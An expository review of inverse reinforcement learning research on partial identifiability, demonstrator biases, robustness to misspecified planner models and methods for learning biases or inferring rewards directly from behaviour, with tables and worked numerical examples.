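*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes exactly which differences between reward functions cannot be inferred from Boltzmann-rational demonstrations. Two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy only if they differ by potential shaping, by moving reward between possible outcomes without changing the average (as with the two journal rewards), or by both. The shaping uses the demonstrator's discount factor, so an assistant that plans with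 a different one may need to tell the two reward functions apart.

For example, suppose a demonstrator is known to have a discount factor of 0.5 and can start a two-evening project that it then has to finish. Under one reward function, the project's rewards are 0 on the first evening and 4 on the second. Under another, they are 5 and −6. The demonstrator values the project at 2 in both cases, so for any given $\beta$ it will start the project equally often under either function. An assistant that doesn't discount would value the project at 4 under the first function and −1 under the second, so it should recommend the project only under the first. But it can't infer which function is correct by watching the demonstrator make this choice.

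*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* proves a similar result for noisy, sophisticated demonstrators whose discounting need not be exponential. Their policy determines the reward function only up to a form of shaping adapted to the way they plan. A known bias can therefore make demonstrations less informative about the reward in ways that matter, as well as more informative. So it makes sense to ask what the learner still doesn't know and whether that affects the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares sources of data in this way.

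### The driving results

The driving task gives the best evidence that the extra information can be useful. Chan and colleagues report both how well a Bayesian learner identified the weight on speed and how well a second algorithm recovered the full list of weights:

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Information gained | Cosine similarity | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
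| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

A return of 1 is the best possible drive, and 0 is what the car would earn by going straight ahead at constant speed.

With a horizon of seven steps, the car merged between the other two whatever its weight on speed, so the learner's uncertainty about that weight barely changed. With the shorter horizons, a car with a high enough weight on speed went off the road to overtake the car in front. The log losses are almost exactly what a learner would get if it found out only which of these two manoeuvres the car had made. The average loss would then be $\log 2$, or 0.693, if two of the four weights lead to overtaking, and three quarters of $\log 3$, or 0.824, if only one does. The short-sighted drivers therefore seem to have revealed little more than roughly whether their weight on speed was high.

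That is still useful, and it reflects more than a change of scale. Changing only the weight on speed changes the trade-off between speed and everything else, and cosine similarity ignores scale. The return was also higher with the two shorter horizons.

However, the test has several weaknesses. The most far-sighted driver planned only seven steps of a tenth of a second each, so the test compares degrees of short-sightedness and includes no rational driver. The cosine similarities and returns come from a single true reward function. The algorithm that produced them started its search at the true weights to avoid getting stuck at a poor solution, so the results show only whether it stayed near those weights, not whether it could have found them. The Bayesian learner was given the exact planning horizon. It also had to treat the driving as partly random, although it was not, because Bayes' rule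 needs a probability for each demonstration.

### Which biases help, and how often

Chan and colleagues compared each bias, at the degree that had worked best, with rational planning. Every bias except loss aversion did significantly better, but the test covered about 806,000 simulated demonstrations, so even a small difference would have been significant. Many other degrees made the demonstrator less informative, especially at the extremes. Most of these biases therefore help at some degree, but this doesn't mean that biased people are usually more informative, because real people's biases aren't set to suit the learner.

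Loss aversion may have failed to help because the formula compresses rewards. A reward of 4 is four times as large as a reward of 1, but the formula reduces that ratio to 2.3, so changing the rewards may change the demonstrator's decisions less often. Chan and colleagues do not test this explanation.

Giles and Chan found that a demonstrator that is still learning can also be more informative than one with a fixed policy. On their grid, this was true at $\beta = 2$ but not at $\beta = 10$. Two of their smaller examples show that how useful the extra information is varies. In one, each action is equally likely to produce an apple or a banana. A demonstrator that knows this has no reason to prefer either action, but one that is still learning tends to repeat an action that happened to produce the fruit it likes. This reveals its preference, which an assistant could use once it had a reliable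 way of getting apples. In the other example, the learning demonstrator let the observer distinguish four reward functions that differ only by shaping. The same policy is best under all four, so this information wouldn't help an assistant in that environment.

*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) studies a simpler setting in which the demonstrator repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. It quantifies a trade-off between how the demonstrator explores and how accurately an observer can estimate the payoffs.

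Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* that imperfect behaviour can be informative even without a model of the bias, if the learner knows roughly how much reward the imperfection loses. They add less skilled demonstrators to an optimal one. Suppose an expert racing driver takes one line through a corner and an amateur takes another. The expert's choice shows only that the first line is at least as good. If the learner also knows that the amateur's line earns at most 0.1 less reward, it can conclude that the two lines are nearly equal. The amateur's line adds information only if it differs from the expert's and the bound is tight. Poiani and colleagues also prove that including the extra demonstrators makes the estimation problem statistically harder.

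*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which several imperfect demonstrators are enough to narrow the possible reward functions down to those that fit an unobserved optimal demonstrator. It also constructs cases in which a method based on Boltzmann-like noise keeps a fixed error, while the paper's method can make the error arbitrarily small. This further supports Chan and colleagues' first finding. But the paper's method needs a correct upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses, and for a real person that loss depends on the reward function the learner is trying to infer.

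Researchers who suspect a bias may prefer to discount the behaviour instead of learning from it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* cites Chan and colleagues' finding that modelling irrationality can improve inference, but its own method uses a language model to estimate how likely each human judgement is to reflect a cognitive bias, and lowers $\beta$ for the suspicious ones. In tests where three quarters of the training judgements favoured the biased answer, models trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often than those trained without the adjustment. Lowering $\beta$ discards whatever the biased answers might have revealed, but that is a reasonable loss to accept if one can tell that a bias is probably present and cannot predict exactly what it does.

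Chan and colleagues suggest the opposite approach of training people to act irrationally, for example short-sightedly, when they demonstrate a task to a robot, so that the robot knows which bias to expect. They say this would need studies with real people, who would have to adopt the bias precisely enough to fit the robot's model. The biased behaviour would also have to be safe to demonstrate, and in the driving task the informative manoeuvre was to leave the road.

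## How much error in the model of the demonstrator can reward inference stand?

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of how a person plans. If a slightly wrong model can ruin the inferred reward, reward inference may never be reliable for people, but if small errors in the model cause only small errors in the reward, every improvement in the model helps. Hong and colleagues proved one result supporting each possibility, and they think the optimistic one is closer to what happens in practice.

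They measure the error in the model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's policy $\pi$ and the policy $\tilde\pi$ that the learner assumes. In a single state, this is

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \tilde\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s;\theta)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s;\theta)}{\tilde\pi(a \mid s;\theta)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two policies agree, and it is large if the demonstrator often takes actions to which the model gives low probability. In the earlier choice between 2 now and $\theta$ two steps later, a myopic demonstrator with $\theta = 4$ and a discount factor of 0.5 takes the far option 27% of the time, while a model of a patient demonstrator predicts 88%, so the divergence is 1.01. With a discount factor of 0.9, the demonstrator takes the far option 78% of the time, and the divergence is only 0.04.

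### A tiny error that ruins the inference

Hong and colleagues' pessimistic result, Theorem 2, applies to any task with continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a demonstrator within that limit for whom the learner's squared error is more than half of the largest squared distance between any two candidate values of $\theta$. The demonstrator must stay within the limit in every state and for every candidate reward, and each observed action must be the one it was most likely to take.

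The proof adapts the demonstrator to the data. Suppose a demonstrator sets a dial anywhere between 0 and 1. Low settings are more rewarding if $\theta$ is near 0, and high settings are more rewarding if it is near 1. The learner observes a single setting of 0.99, assumes Boltzmann rationality and infers that $\theta$ is near 1. But the demonstrator's $\theta$ is near 0, and it behaves as the model predicts for that $\theta$ except in a tiny interval around 0.99, where its probability density is a billion times higher. If the interval is a trillionth wide, the demonstrator chooses a setting in it about six times in ten thousand, so the divergence is only about 0.01. Yet 0.99 is its most likely setting, and a learner whose model included the interval would infer the right $\theta$. The general proof puts such an interval around every observed action and makes the intervals narrower as the number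 of observations grows.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely to happen in practice, because the demonstrator's quirk has to coincide with the actions the learner happened to see. The demonstrator would also rarely take those actions. A learner who watched it set the dial thousands of times would see it favour low settings and infer a low $\theta$, even with the slightly wrong model. So the theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every data set, but it doesn't show that slightly wrong models usually mislead.

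### When a small error stays small

The optimistic result, Theorem 3, averages over the data that the demonstrator would really produce:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D(\pi \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

The divergence on the right is averaged over the states the demonstrator visits and concerns only the true reward. The constant $c$ comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against $\theta$, must bend downwards everywhere by at least $c$. Once an action has become less likely as $\theta$ rises, it therefore can't become more likely again.

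The bound holds with plenty of data because the learner then picks the $\hat\theta$ that makes the observed actions most probable on average. No model can predict those actions better than the demonstrator's own probabilities do, so the average log probability at $\theta^*$ is below its maximum, at $\hat\theta$, by at most the divergence. Log-concavity makes the average log probability fall by at least $c/2$ times the squared distance from $\hat\theta$, so the squared distance between $\theta^*$ and $\hat\theta$ is at most $2/c$ times the divergence. This argument needs only the learner's own model to be log-concave, which an experimenter can check, although Hong and colleagues assume it of the demonstrator as well.

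In the choice between 2 now and $\theta$ later, suppose the learner assumes patience and knows that $\theta$ is between 1 and 4. The curve is flattest at $\theta = 4$, where $c$ is about 0.105, so $2/c$ is about 19. If the true $\theta$ is 4 and the learner sees unlimited choices, the results are:

| Demonstrator's discount factor | Divergence | Inferred θ | Squared error | Theorem's limit on squared error |
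|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 19.2 |

The limit is informative for the mildly myopic demonstrator but not for the very myopic one, because the squared error in this range cannot exceed 9. The limit also falls slowly because it applies to the *squared* error, so halving the guaranteed distance from the truth requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

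Hong and colleagues go on to bound the divergence itself for two biases, false beliefs about the environment and a wrong discount factor $\gamma$. For the discount factor, the bound is

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma)}\;|\tilde\gamma-\gamma|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. This grows in proportion to the learner's mistake, but it is very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it allows a divergence of up to 167.

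Log-concavity can fail in ordinary situations. In Hong and colleagues' counterexample, a grid with nine cells, going up from the centre lets the agent reach the larger of two rewards, $\theta$ and $10 - \theta$, so going up is best only if $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6. Similarly, someone who takes the bus into town may be going to the library or to the cinema. In such cases the curve has two peaks, and a small error in the model can change which is higher, moving the estimate from one end of the range to the other.

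### Simulated pilots and a cloned one

Hong and colleagues simulated demonstrators with several natural biases to find out whether they behave like the adversarial demonstrator or the log-concave one. Their first tests used three 8-by-4 grids with a distant goal, some lava and a nearer waypoint. The waypoint was worth 1 and the goal was worth 3. The learner had to infer the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. Some demonstrators underestimated this risk and headed for the goal even when the waypoint was better. Others had a low discount factor and settled for the waypoint. The researchers calculated exactly how often each demonstrator would visit each state, so there was no sampling noise.

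In all three grids, small divergences came with small errors in the inferred reward, and the errors grew less than in proportion to the divergence. The divergence predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did. In one grid, the same mistake about the risk of slipping caused a larger reward error than in the other two, but it also changed the demonstrator's behaviour more.

The results were similar in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game. The unknown $\theta$ was the horizontal position of the landing pad, which had 32 possible values. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft sideways, and others had not finished learning to fly.

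Hong and colleagues then collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled games and used this clone as the "true human". The learner's model followed the clone with probability $\alpha$ and a near-optimal pilot otherwise. As $\alpha$ rose, both the divergence and the error in the inferred pad position fell, and a small divergence never produced a terrible estimate.

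The game fixed where the pad was, so the experiment had a known reward parameter to score against. It is good evidence that mistakes resembling human ones need not be adversarial, but weaker evidence about inferring what a person wants, because the demonstrator was a program that averaged ten players, some of whom may have had different faults. The model also improved unusually directly, since each increase in $\alpha$ moved it straight towards the clone until it was exactly right at $\alpha = 1$. A psychologist who corrects one bias in a model may leave another that the first had been cancelling out. Theorem 3 does not rule this out, because lowering an upper bound on the error does not necessarily lower the error itself.

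### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determine by proof alone which mistakes about the planner are harmless. They give the learner unlimited data, so it finds a reward function that exactly reproduces the demonstrator's policy under the assumed planner. A mistake is harmless if this reward function is always equivalent to the true one, whatever the true one is. The weaker of their two standards of equivalence requires the two reward functions to have the same best policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

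| Learner assumes | Same best policies if the demonstrator... | Same ranking of all policies if the demonstrator... |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | is exactly as assumed | (no guarantee, even if the assumption is right) |
| Boltzmann rationality | gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest | is Boltzmann-rational with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | (no simple description) | maximises causal entropy with any weight on randomness |

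The Boltzmann model tolerates a fair amount of error by the weaker standard. A demonstrator that picks a random action 10% of the time and the best one otherwise is not Boltzmann-rational, but the learner would still find the best policy. The guarantee does not cover the myopic demonstrator who picks the far option only 27% of the time when it is better.

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, except in environments where actions make no difference. The result for discounting surprised Skalse and Abate, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. The earlier two-evening project shows why a wrong discount factor leads to errors. A demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.5 behaves the same way under both of its reward functions, so a learner that wrongly assumes no discounting reaches the same conclusion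 in both cases. Without discounting, the project is worth doing under only one of the reward functions, so the learner must be wrong in one case.

This theorem requires exact equivalence, but Skalse and Abate expected a *nearly* correct discount factor to lead to nearly correct policies. In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they instead call a model robust if the inferred reward is always within a chosen STARC distance of the true one. They conclude that even very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

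### Why the proofs point in different directions

The two groups' theorems are compatible because they concern different sets of possible rewards. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the learner knows everything about the reward function except one number. In Skalse and Abate's main results, the reward for every transition is unknown. Suppose the project's two evenings are worth 0 and 4, and the learner knows the first value. It then infers 2 instead of 4 for the second evening, but still correctly recommends the project over doing nothing. It can get the sign wrong only if both evenings' rewards are unknown.

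Hong and colleagues assume that a single $\theta$ fits the data best, and they treat ambiguity about the reward as a separate issue. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. Their objection matters for Theorem 3 because potential shaping changes the reward function without changing a Boltzmann-rational policy. If the learner allows every reward function, the log probability is therefore flat in some directions. The constant $c$ is then zero and $2/c$ is infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

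Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold if the possible rewards are restricted enough. For example, if the learner knows that only one transition carries reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm because it doesn't affect which policies are best. Prior knowledge about the reward can therefore make up for some ignorance about the planner. They also object that Hong and colleagues leave log-concavity largely unexamined and don't say whether to expect it in typical cases.

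The two groups also measure error differently. Suppose a student values an evening of writing 0.01 less than an evening of rest, but a slight unmodelled habit makes them write on 50.25% of evenings. A Boltzmann learner with $\beta = 1$ infers that they value writing 0.01 *more*. The squared error is 0.0004, which is negligible, as Theorem 3 would lead one to expect. But the inferred reward ranks the student's two options in the wrong order, so its STARC distance from the true reward is as large as possible.

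Which measure is more useful depends on what the assistant will do. If it only advises on this choice, the mistake does the student almost no harm. If it arranges the student's whole life around the inferred preference, the direction matters more than the size. Squared distance is a poor measure for that use, so Hong and colleagues' optimism is best supported for tasks like theirs, where the scale and form of the reward are known.

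*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a guarantee between these two positions. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, but allows many unknown weights. It measures error by how much reward a policy trained on the estimate would lose. If the model of the demonstrator is wrong, for example because it uses the wrong $\beta$, the guarantee still holds with an extra error proportional to how suboptimal the demonstrator is. The guarantee is therefore useful for slightly imperfect experts but weak for demonstrators who make large mistakes.

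### A correct model that is still not enough

A learner that knows the demonstrator's discount factor also fails on the two-evening project if the assistant discounts differently. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* proves that noisy versions of resolute, naive and sophisticated planners cause the same problem, even with unlimited data.

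The paper's example is a gym, where the rewards are $-1$ for buying a membership, $-16$ for exercising, 30 for the benefits one step later, and 0 for going home. The demonstrator is a hyperbolic discounter with $k = 1$, so it divides rewards one step away by 2 and rewards two steps away by 3. Before joining, it values the whole plan at $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$. After joining, it values exercising at $-16 + 15 = -1$. A naive demonstrator therefore buys a membership and goes home. A learner that assumed optimal planning with exponential discounting could explain this only by concluding that the demonstrator didn't mind paying for the membership.

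Knowing the right planner would prevent that mistake, but it would not determine the rewards. One theorem shows that, in almost any environment where tasks end after a limited number of steps, every reward function has another that produces the same noisy behaviour but has different best policies for an assistant that discounts exponentially. The only exception is an assistant that discounts the next step by the same factor as the demonstrator, which would be 0.5 in the gym. A second theorem shows that even this assistant has the problem in some environments. The paper allows any reward function, as in Skalse and Abate's other work, so knowing some of the rewards could again help. It leaves the effect of assuming the wrong discount *function* to later research.

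### When the wrong model cannot fit the behaviour

All of Skalse and Abate's guarantees require that the learner's model can reproduce whatever the demonstrator does. Banerjee and colleagues give an example where it can't, using one of their simulated drivers with limited attention, which tended to notice traffic cones and overlook ice. They recorded 100 of the driver's trips and asked whether a learner that assumed unlimited attention could explain them by inferring that the driver liked ice.

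The learner was given the true rewards for cones, parked cars and the goal. It could add a bonus for driving on ice and another for driving on ice between cones, and fit the discount factor, a rate of purely random actions and $\beta$. Even the best fit was poor. The original driver crossed the two ice patches between the cones about equally often, but the fitted driver used the first and mostly avoided the second. The fitted driver also drove more erratically and sometimes never reached the goal.

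A bad fit at least shows the researcher that something is wrong, whereas the myopic demonstrator's choices gave no such sign. But Banerjee and colleagues looked for a scenario in which the standard method would fail, and they allowed only two possible bonuses. If they had allowed a separate reward for every action in every state, the bad fit would probably have disappeared, since a reward function that flexible can fit almost any behaviour.

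Improving a model's fit to behavior does not necessarily change the inferred reward. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing simulated roads and 47 people overtaking cars in a driving game. They let the assumed planning depth vary with the situation, which raised the share of actions predicted correctly from 55% to 65% in the road-crossing task and from 63% to 72% in the driving game. The inferred reward was still consistent with the one from the standard model. This could mean that the standard model's reward was already about right, or that both models made the same mistake.

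### Bounding the mistakes instead of modelling them

If even a good model of the planner can be wrong in harmful ways, one alternative is to assume less. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim and colleagues assume only an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses. For a demonstrator $k$ with limit $\epsilon_k$, they keep every reward function $r$ for which

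$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the total discounted reward that policy $\pi$ earns under $r$. They then keep only the reward functions that pass this test for every demonstrator. Each new demonstrator can shrink this *feasible set* but never enlarge it. The rewards have to be on a fixed scale, since doubling them would double the loss.

The limits take the place of the assumed planner. Suppose a demonstrator always takes 2 now instead of $\theta$ later, and the learner is given a limit of 0.5 on the loss from this choice. The learner infers that $\theta$ is at most 2.5. If the demonstrator is myopic and $\theta$ is 4, the choice loses 2, so the learner has excluded the true value. A limit of 2 would have kept the true value, but also every smaller one. Assuming less about the demonstrator therefore makes false conclusions easier to avoid, but it can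 leave the learner with very little information.

Several demonstrators with different weaknesses can make up for this. Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that offered shortcuts. In one experiment, each demonstrator knew about only one portal. They scored each inferred reward function by how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best possible behaviour under that function, so lower scores are better. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, the score fell from 0.389 to 0.043. The score for a maximum-entropy learner barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because the learner treated the routes most demonstrators took as the desirable ones.

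The method also did better with a small language model that learned to use five arithmetic tools from five simulated demonstrators, each competent with only one tool. With all five demonstrators, the inferred reward preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one about 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy learner averaged 32% across the experiment, below the 50% expected from a reward function with no preferences.

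A reward function that gives every action the same value passes every test, because no demonstrator loses anything under it. It would also get a perfect score on the grid. Kim and colleagues avoid choosing it by also assuming that some baseline policy is much worse than the demonstrators. They then pick the feasible reward function that separates the two the most. For language models, the natural baseline is the model before training.

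When nobody knows the right limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking performance on validation data. This is feasible when someone can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, as in arithmetic. For the student's deadline, the check would require knowing how much margin the student wanted.

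## Can the bias be learned instead of assumed?

A learner could try to infer the planner from data instead of assuming a planner or a limit on its mistakes. Shah and colleagues tried this because nobody has a complete list of human biases, so any bias a researcher writes into the learner will be wrong for somebody. Behaviour alone can't identify the planner, since any reward function fits any policy if the planner is free to vary. Shah and colleagues therefore gave the learner extra information. One method used the true rewards for some tasks, and the other used a starting point close to optimal planning.

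### A network that plans

For the planner, Shah and colleagues used a *value iteration network*, a neural network whose layers imitate the repeated steps for solving the Bellman equation. It takes a map of a grid and a reward for each square. In each round, it estimates the value of every action in every square from the values of nearby squares, then takes the highest as the square's new value. The network learns how much weight to give each nearby square, whereas an ordinary program would use the true transition probabilities. Its plans can therefore match those of someone who overestimates the chance that a move will work. After ten rounds, it outputs a probability for each action in each square.

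Training reduces the mismatch between these probabilities and the demonstrator's policy. It can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the planner, hold the planner fixed and adjust the rewards, or adjust both at once. The two methods combine these operations differently.

The *known-rewards* learner has some tasks where it knows the demonstrator's reward function:

1. Train the planner on the tasks with known rewards.
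2. Freeze the planner and find the rewards that make it reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour in the other tasks.

The *optimal-start* learner knows none of the demonstrator's rewards:

1. Simulate an optimal agent on random grids and train the planner to imitate it.
2. Use this planner to make a first estimate of the demonstrator's rewards.
3. Adjust the planner and the rewards together until they fit the demonstrator's behaviour.

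Both methods assume that the demonstrator plans the same way in every task, so they use one network for all tasks, with a penalty on large weights to keep it simple. The optimal-start learner also assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal, but the algorithm doesn't measure how close. Filan (2020), interviewing Rohin Shah about the paper, pointed out that the strength of this assumption depends on details such as how long training lasts. Shah agreed that a penalty for moving away from the optimal planner would probably be easier to control. He had used the optimal start because it was the first approach he thought of and it seemed to work.

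### What the network gained and lost

The tests used random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards, some of them negative. Six demonstrators planned without noise: an optimal one, a myopic one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, and one overconfident and one underconfident about where their moves would take them. A second version of each, with Boltzmann noise added, brought the total to twelve.

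Each learner that adapted to a demonstrator saw 8,000 of the demonstrator's policies, one per grid. A policy specifies what the demonstrator would do in every open square, and at least half of each grid's 196 squares were open, so the 8,000 policies were equivalent to at least 784,000 choices. The known-rewards learner also received the rewards for 7,000 of the grids and had to infer them for the other 1,000.

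For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent, then used it to infer every demonstrator's rewards without adapting it. The table shows how much of the maximum true reward an assistant could earn by planning with the inferred rewards. The columns for demonstrators with and without noise are averages of the paper's individual results.

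| Learner | Six demonstrators without noise | Six demonstrators with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Known-rewards learner | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Optimal-start learner | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |

Both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions on average. But a researcher who knew only whether the demonstrator was noisy, and picked the better fixed assumption for each case, would have averaged 85.7%. The optimal-start learner did barely better, so its advantage may come mostly from adapting to noise rather than from correcting particular biases.

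The known-rewards learner did gain more, mostly on two demonstrators. It recovered about 99% of the reward from the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, compared with 76% and 77% for the optimal-start learner. It was also about four percentage points ahead on the two hyperbolic discounters without noise and on the noisy myopic demonstrator. But it did worse on six of the others, so the optimal-start learner had a slightly higher average over the ten demonstrators other than the noisy hyperbolic discounters, at 88.4% to 87.7%. Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more. According to the paper, they didn't because most of the simulated demonstrators were close to optimal, and only the optimal-start learner took advantage of this.

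Using the network instead of an exact planner lowered performance. When the demonstrator was optimal, the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward and the known-rewards learner 86.9%. (For the optimal-start learner, the paper's text gives 86.2% and its full results give 88.5%. The lower figure matches the result for a variant that alternated between adjusting the planner and adjusting the rewards.) Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

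Their conclusion holds for the demonstrators without noise. The exact planner beat both learning methods on all six, even though it assumed the demonstrator was optimal and five of them were not. It failed on some of the noisy demonstrators, recovering only 8.7% of the reward from the one whose only flaw was Boltzmann noise. The experiment did not include an exact planner that assumed Boltzmann rationality, which is what most researchers would have used. Shah told Filan he would expect that planner to do better than the network version.

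Some of the network's loss may come from its limit of ten rounds. Information about a reward spreads only to nearby squares in each round, and a route around walls on a 14-by-14 grid can be much longer than ten steps. Shah thought the network in his experiments planned over too short a horizon to represent optimal planning exactly.

### Good predictions from worthless rewards

Shah and colleagues also tried training the planner and the rewards together without the optimal start. An assistant using these rewards earned 2.6% of the maximum. The figure was the same for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred rewards depended little on the demonstrator. Shah explained to Filan that an assistant following random rewards would earn about zero on average, because the true rewards were roughly symmetric around zero. If the learner had found the true rewards in some runs and their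 negatives in others, the scores would have swung between large gains and large losses. They varied much less, so the inferred rewards seem to have been arbitrary.

Yet this learner was the best at predicting what the demonstrators would do. The researchers moved the walls, kept the rewards the same, and checked how many of the demonstrator's actions each learner got right. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator:

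| Learner | Share of maximum reward | Actions predicted correctly after the walls moved |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Optimal-start learner | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Known-rewards learner | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Joint training without the optimal start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Without the true rewards, an experimenter could judge the learners only by their predictions, and would choose the one whose rewards were useless. The predictions were for new layouts, which is a harder test than holding back some choices from the same grids. But the planner could still predict behaviour in a new layout using its own arbitrary rewards, which would be useless to an assistant that took them and planned properly.

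Prediction accuracy was also a poor guide to which approaches obtained more reward. On average over the twelve demonstrators, the two fixed assumptions and the two learning methods all predicted between 59% and 61% of actions, but their shares of the reward ranged from 67.0% to 89.5%.

According to the paper, high accuracy is difficult because several actions are often equally good. To reach a square up and to the right, for example, either move is a good start, and a learner with the correct rewards may guess the wrong one. A trained network could learn how the demonstrator breaks such ties, but the exact planner could not. Still, a guess between two equally good actions is right half the time, and random guessing among all five actions would score 20%. Ties therefore probably don't fully explain the exact planner's 25.7%, and it would be unwise to read much into that number. Ties also don't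 explain the low share of the reward earned by the learner trained without the optimal start, because that share does not depend on how anyone breaks ties.

### Going straight from behaviour to reward

The known-rewards learner builds a planner and then has to search for rewards that make the planner reproduce the behaviour. In Supervised Reward Inference, Schwarzer and colleagues use the same kind of examples to train a network that goes directly from behaviour to reward. One part of the network, $f$, condenses several recordings of behaviour, $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N$, into a summary of the task. Another part, $g$, takes this summary and a state $s$ and predicts the reward there. Training makes the average squared error as small as possible:

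$$\min_{f,\,g}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(s,\, f(\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N)) - r(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

The states with known rewards do not have to be states that the demonstrator visited.

The proof that this is optimal with enough examples has two steps. First, the mean minimises expected squared error, so the network learns to predict each state's average reward across all the tasks in which demonstrators behaved this way. Second, an assistant's expected total reward is a sum of expected rewards, so planning with these averages gives the highest expected total possible given the observed behaviour.

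Suppose again that a demonstrator chooses between 2 now and $\theta$ two steps later, where $\theta$ is 1 or 4 with equal probability. If the training examples come from myopic demonstrators with a discount factor of 0.5, the network learns to estimate $\theta$ at 2.39 after the near option is chosen and at 2.93 after the far one. Bayes' rule gives the same averages when the discount factor is known, but the network learns them without having discounting built in.

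The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and vary continuously between states, and that the network is flexible enough to represent the correct averages. It also assumes that training finds the best possible fit, that the states with known rewards cover the whole environment, and that the behaviour comes from the same distribution in training and in use. Even when these assumptions hold, the theorem does not specify how many examples are enough. The best possible estimate may also be poor. For example, if a demonstrator behaves identically under every reward function, the network can do no better than predict the overall average.

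Schwarzer and colleagues reran Shah and colleagues' tests with 5,000 training examples and 2,000 validation examples. Their method came close to the maximum reward for all twelve demonstrators, and matched or beat the known-rewards learner on each. The earlier loss therefore seems to have come from learning a planner and then inverting it, rather than from a lack of information in the examples. However, the rerun kept the original score, which mostly depends on finding the best square.

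The method also worked on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal. The demonstrator only reached towards the goal and never touched the object. The score is 0 if the object stays as far from the goal as it started, and 1 if it is at the goal throughout. A policy trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.822, while one trained on the true rewards scored 0.903. Three standard imitation methods, which copied the demonstrator's reaching motion, scored zero or less.

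In another test, the arm only had to reach the goal, but the demonstrator circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace. The policy still scored 0.93, compared with 0.96 for the true rewards. Heavy random noise hurt performance more. Going to the mirror image of the goal is a large mistake, but anyone who knows about the mirroring can use it to locate the goal. Some biases similarly made Chan and colleagues' demonstrators more informative.

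These results took a lot of data: 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations (or 10 for the circling demonstrator) and 10,000 states with known rewards. With 80 tasks and 100 such states in each, the policies learned from the circling demonstrator scored 0.50 on reaching and 0.02 on carrying. If the states with known rewards didn't cover everywhere a policy might go, the network also sometimes predicted high rewards in the wrong places, and the policy learned to exploit those errors.

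### Where would the examples come from?

A simulation can supply any number of behaviours paired with true rewards, but researchers lack such pairs for real people. If they had 5,000 of them, they could use them to score any learner. Learning from known rewards requires the same missing pairs as training data. Shah told Filan that the known-rewards version was "unrealistic in practice" but useful for building intuition. Schwarzer and colleagues, who took all their rewards from simulators, call it an important open problem to extend their method to rewards estimated from, for example, preferences or facial expressions.

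Errors in those estimates would carry over to the learner. If every student overstated the margin they wanted by ten days, a network trained on their reports would add ten days to everyone's margin, and testing it on more of their reports would not reveal the error. Random mistakes matter less because they average out as the number of reports grows.

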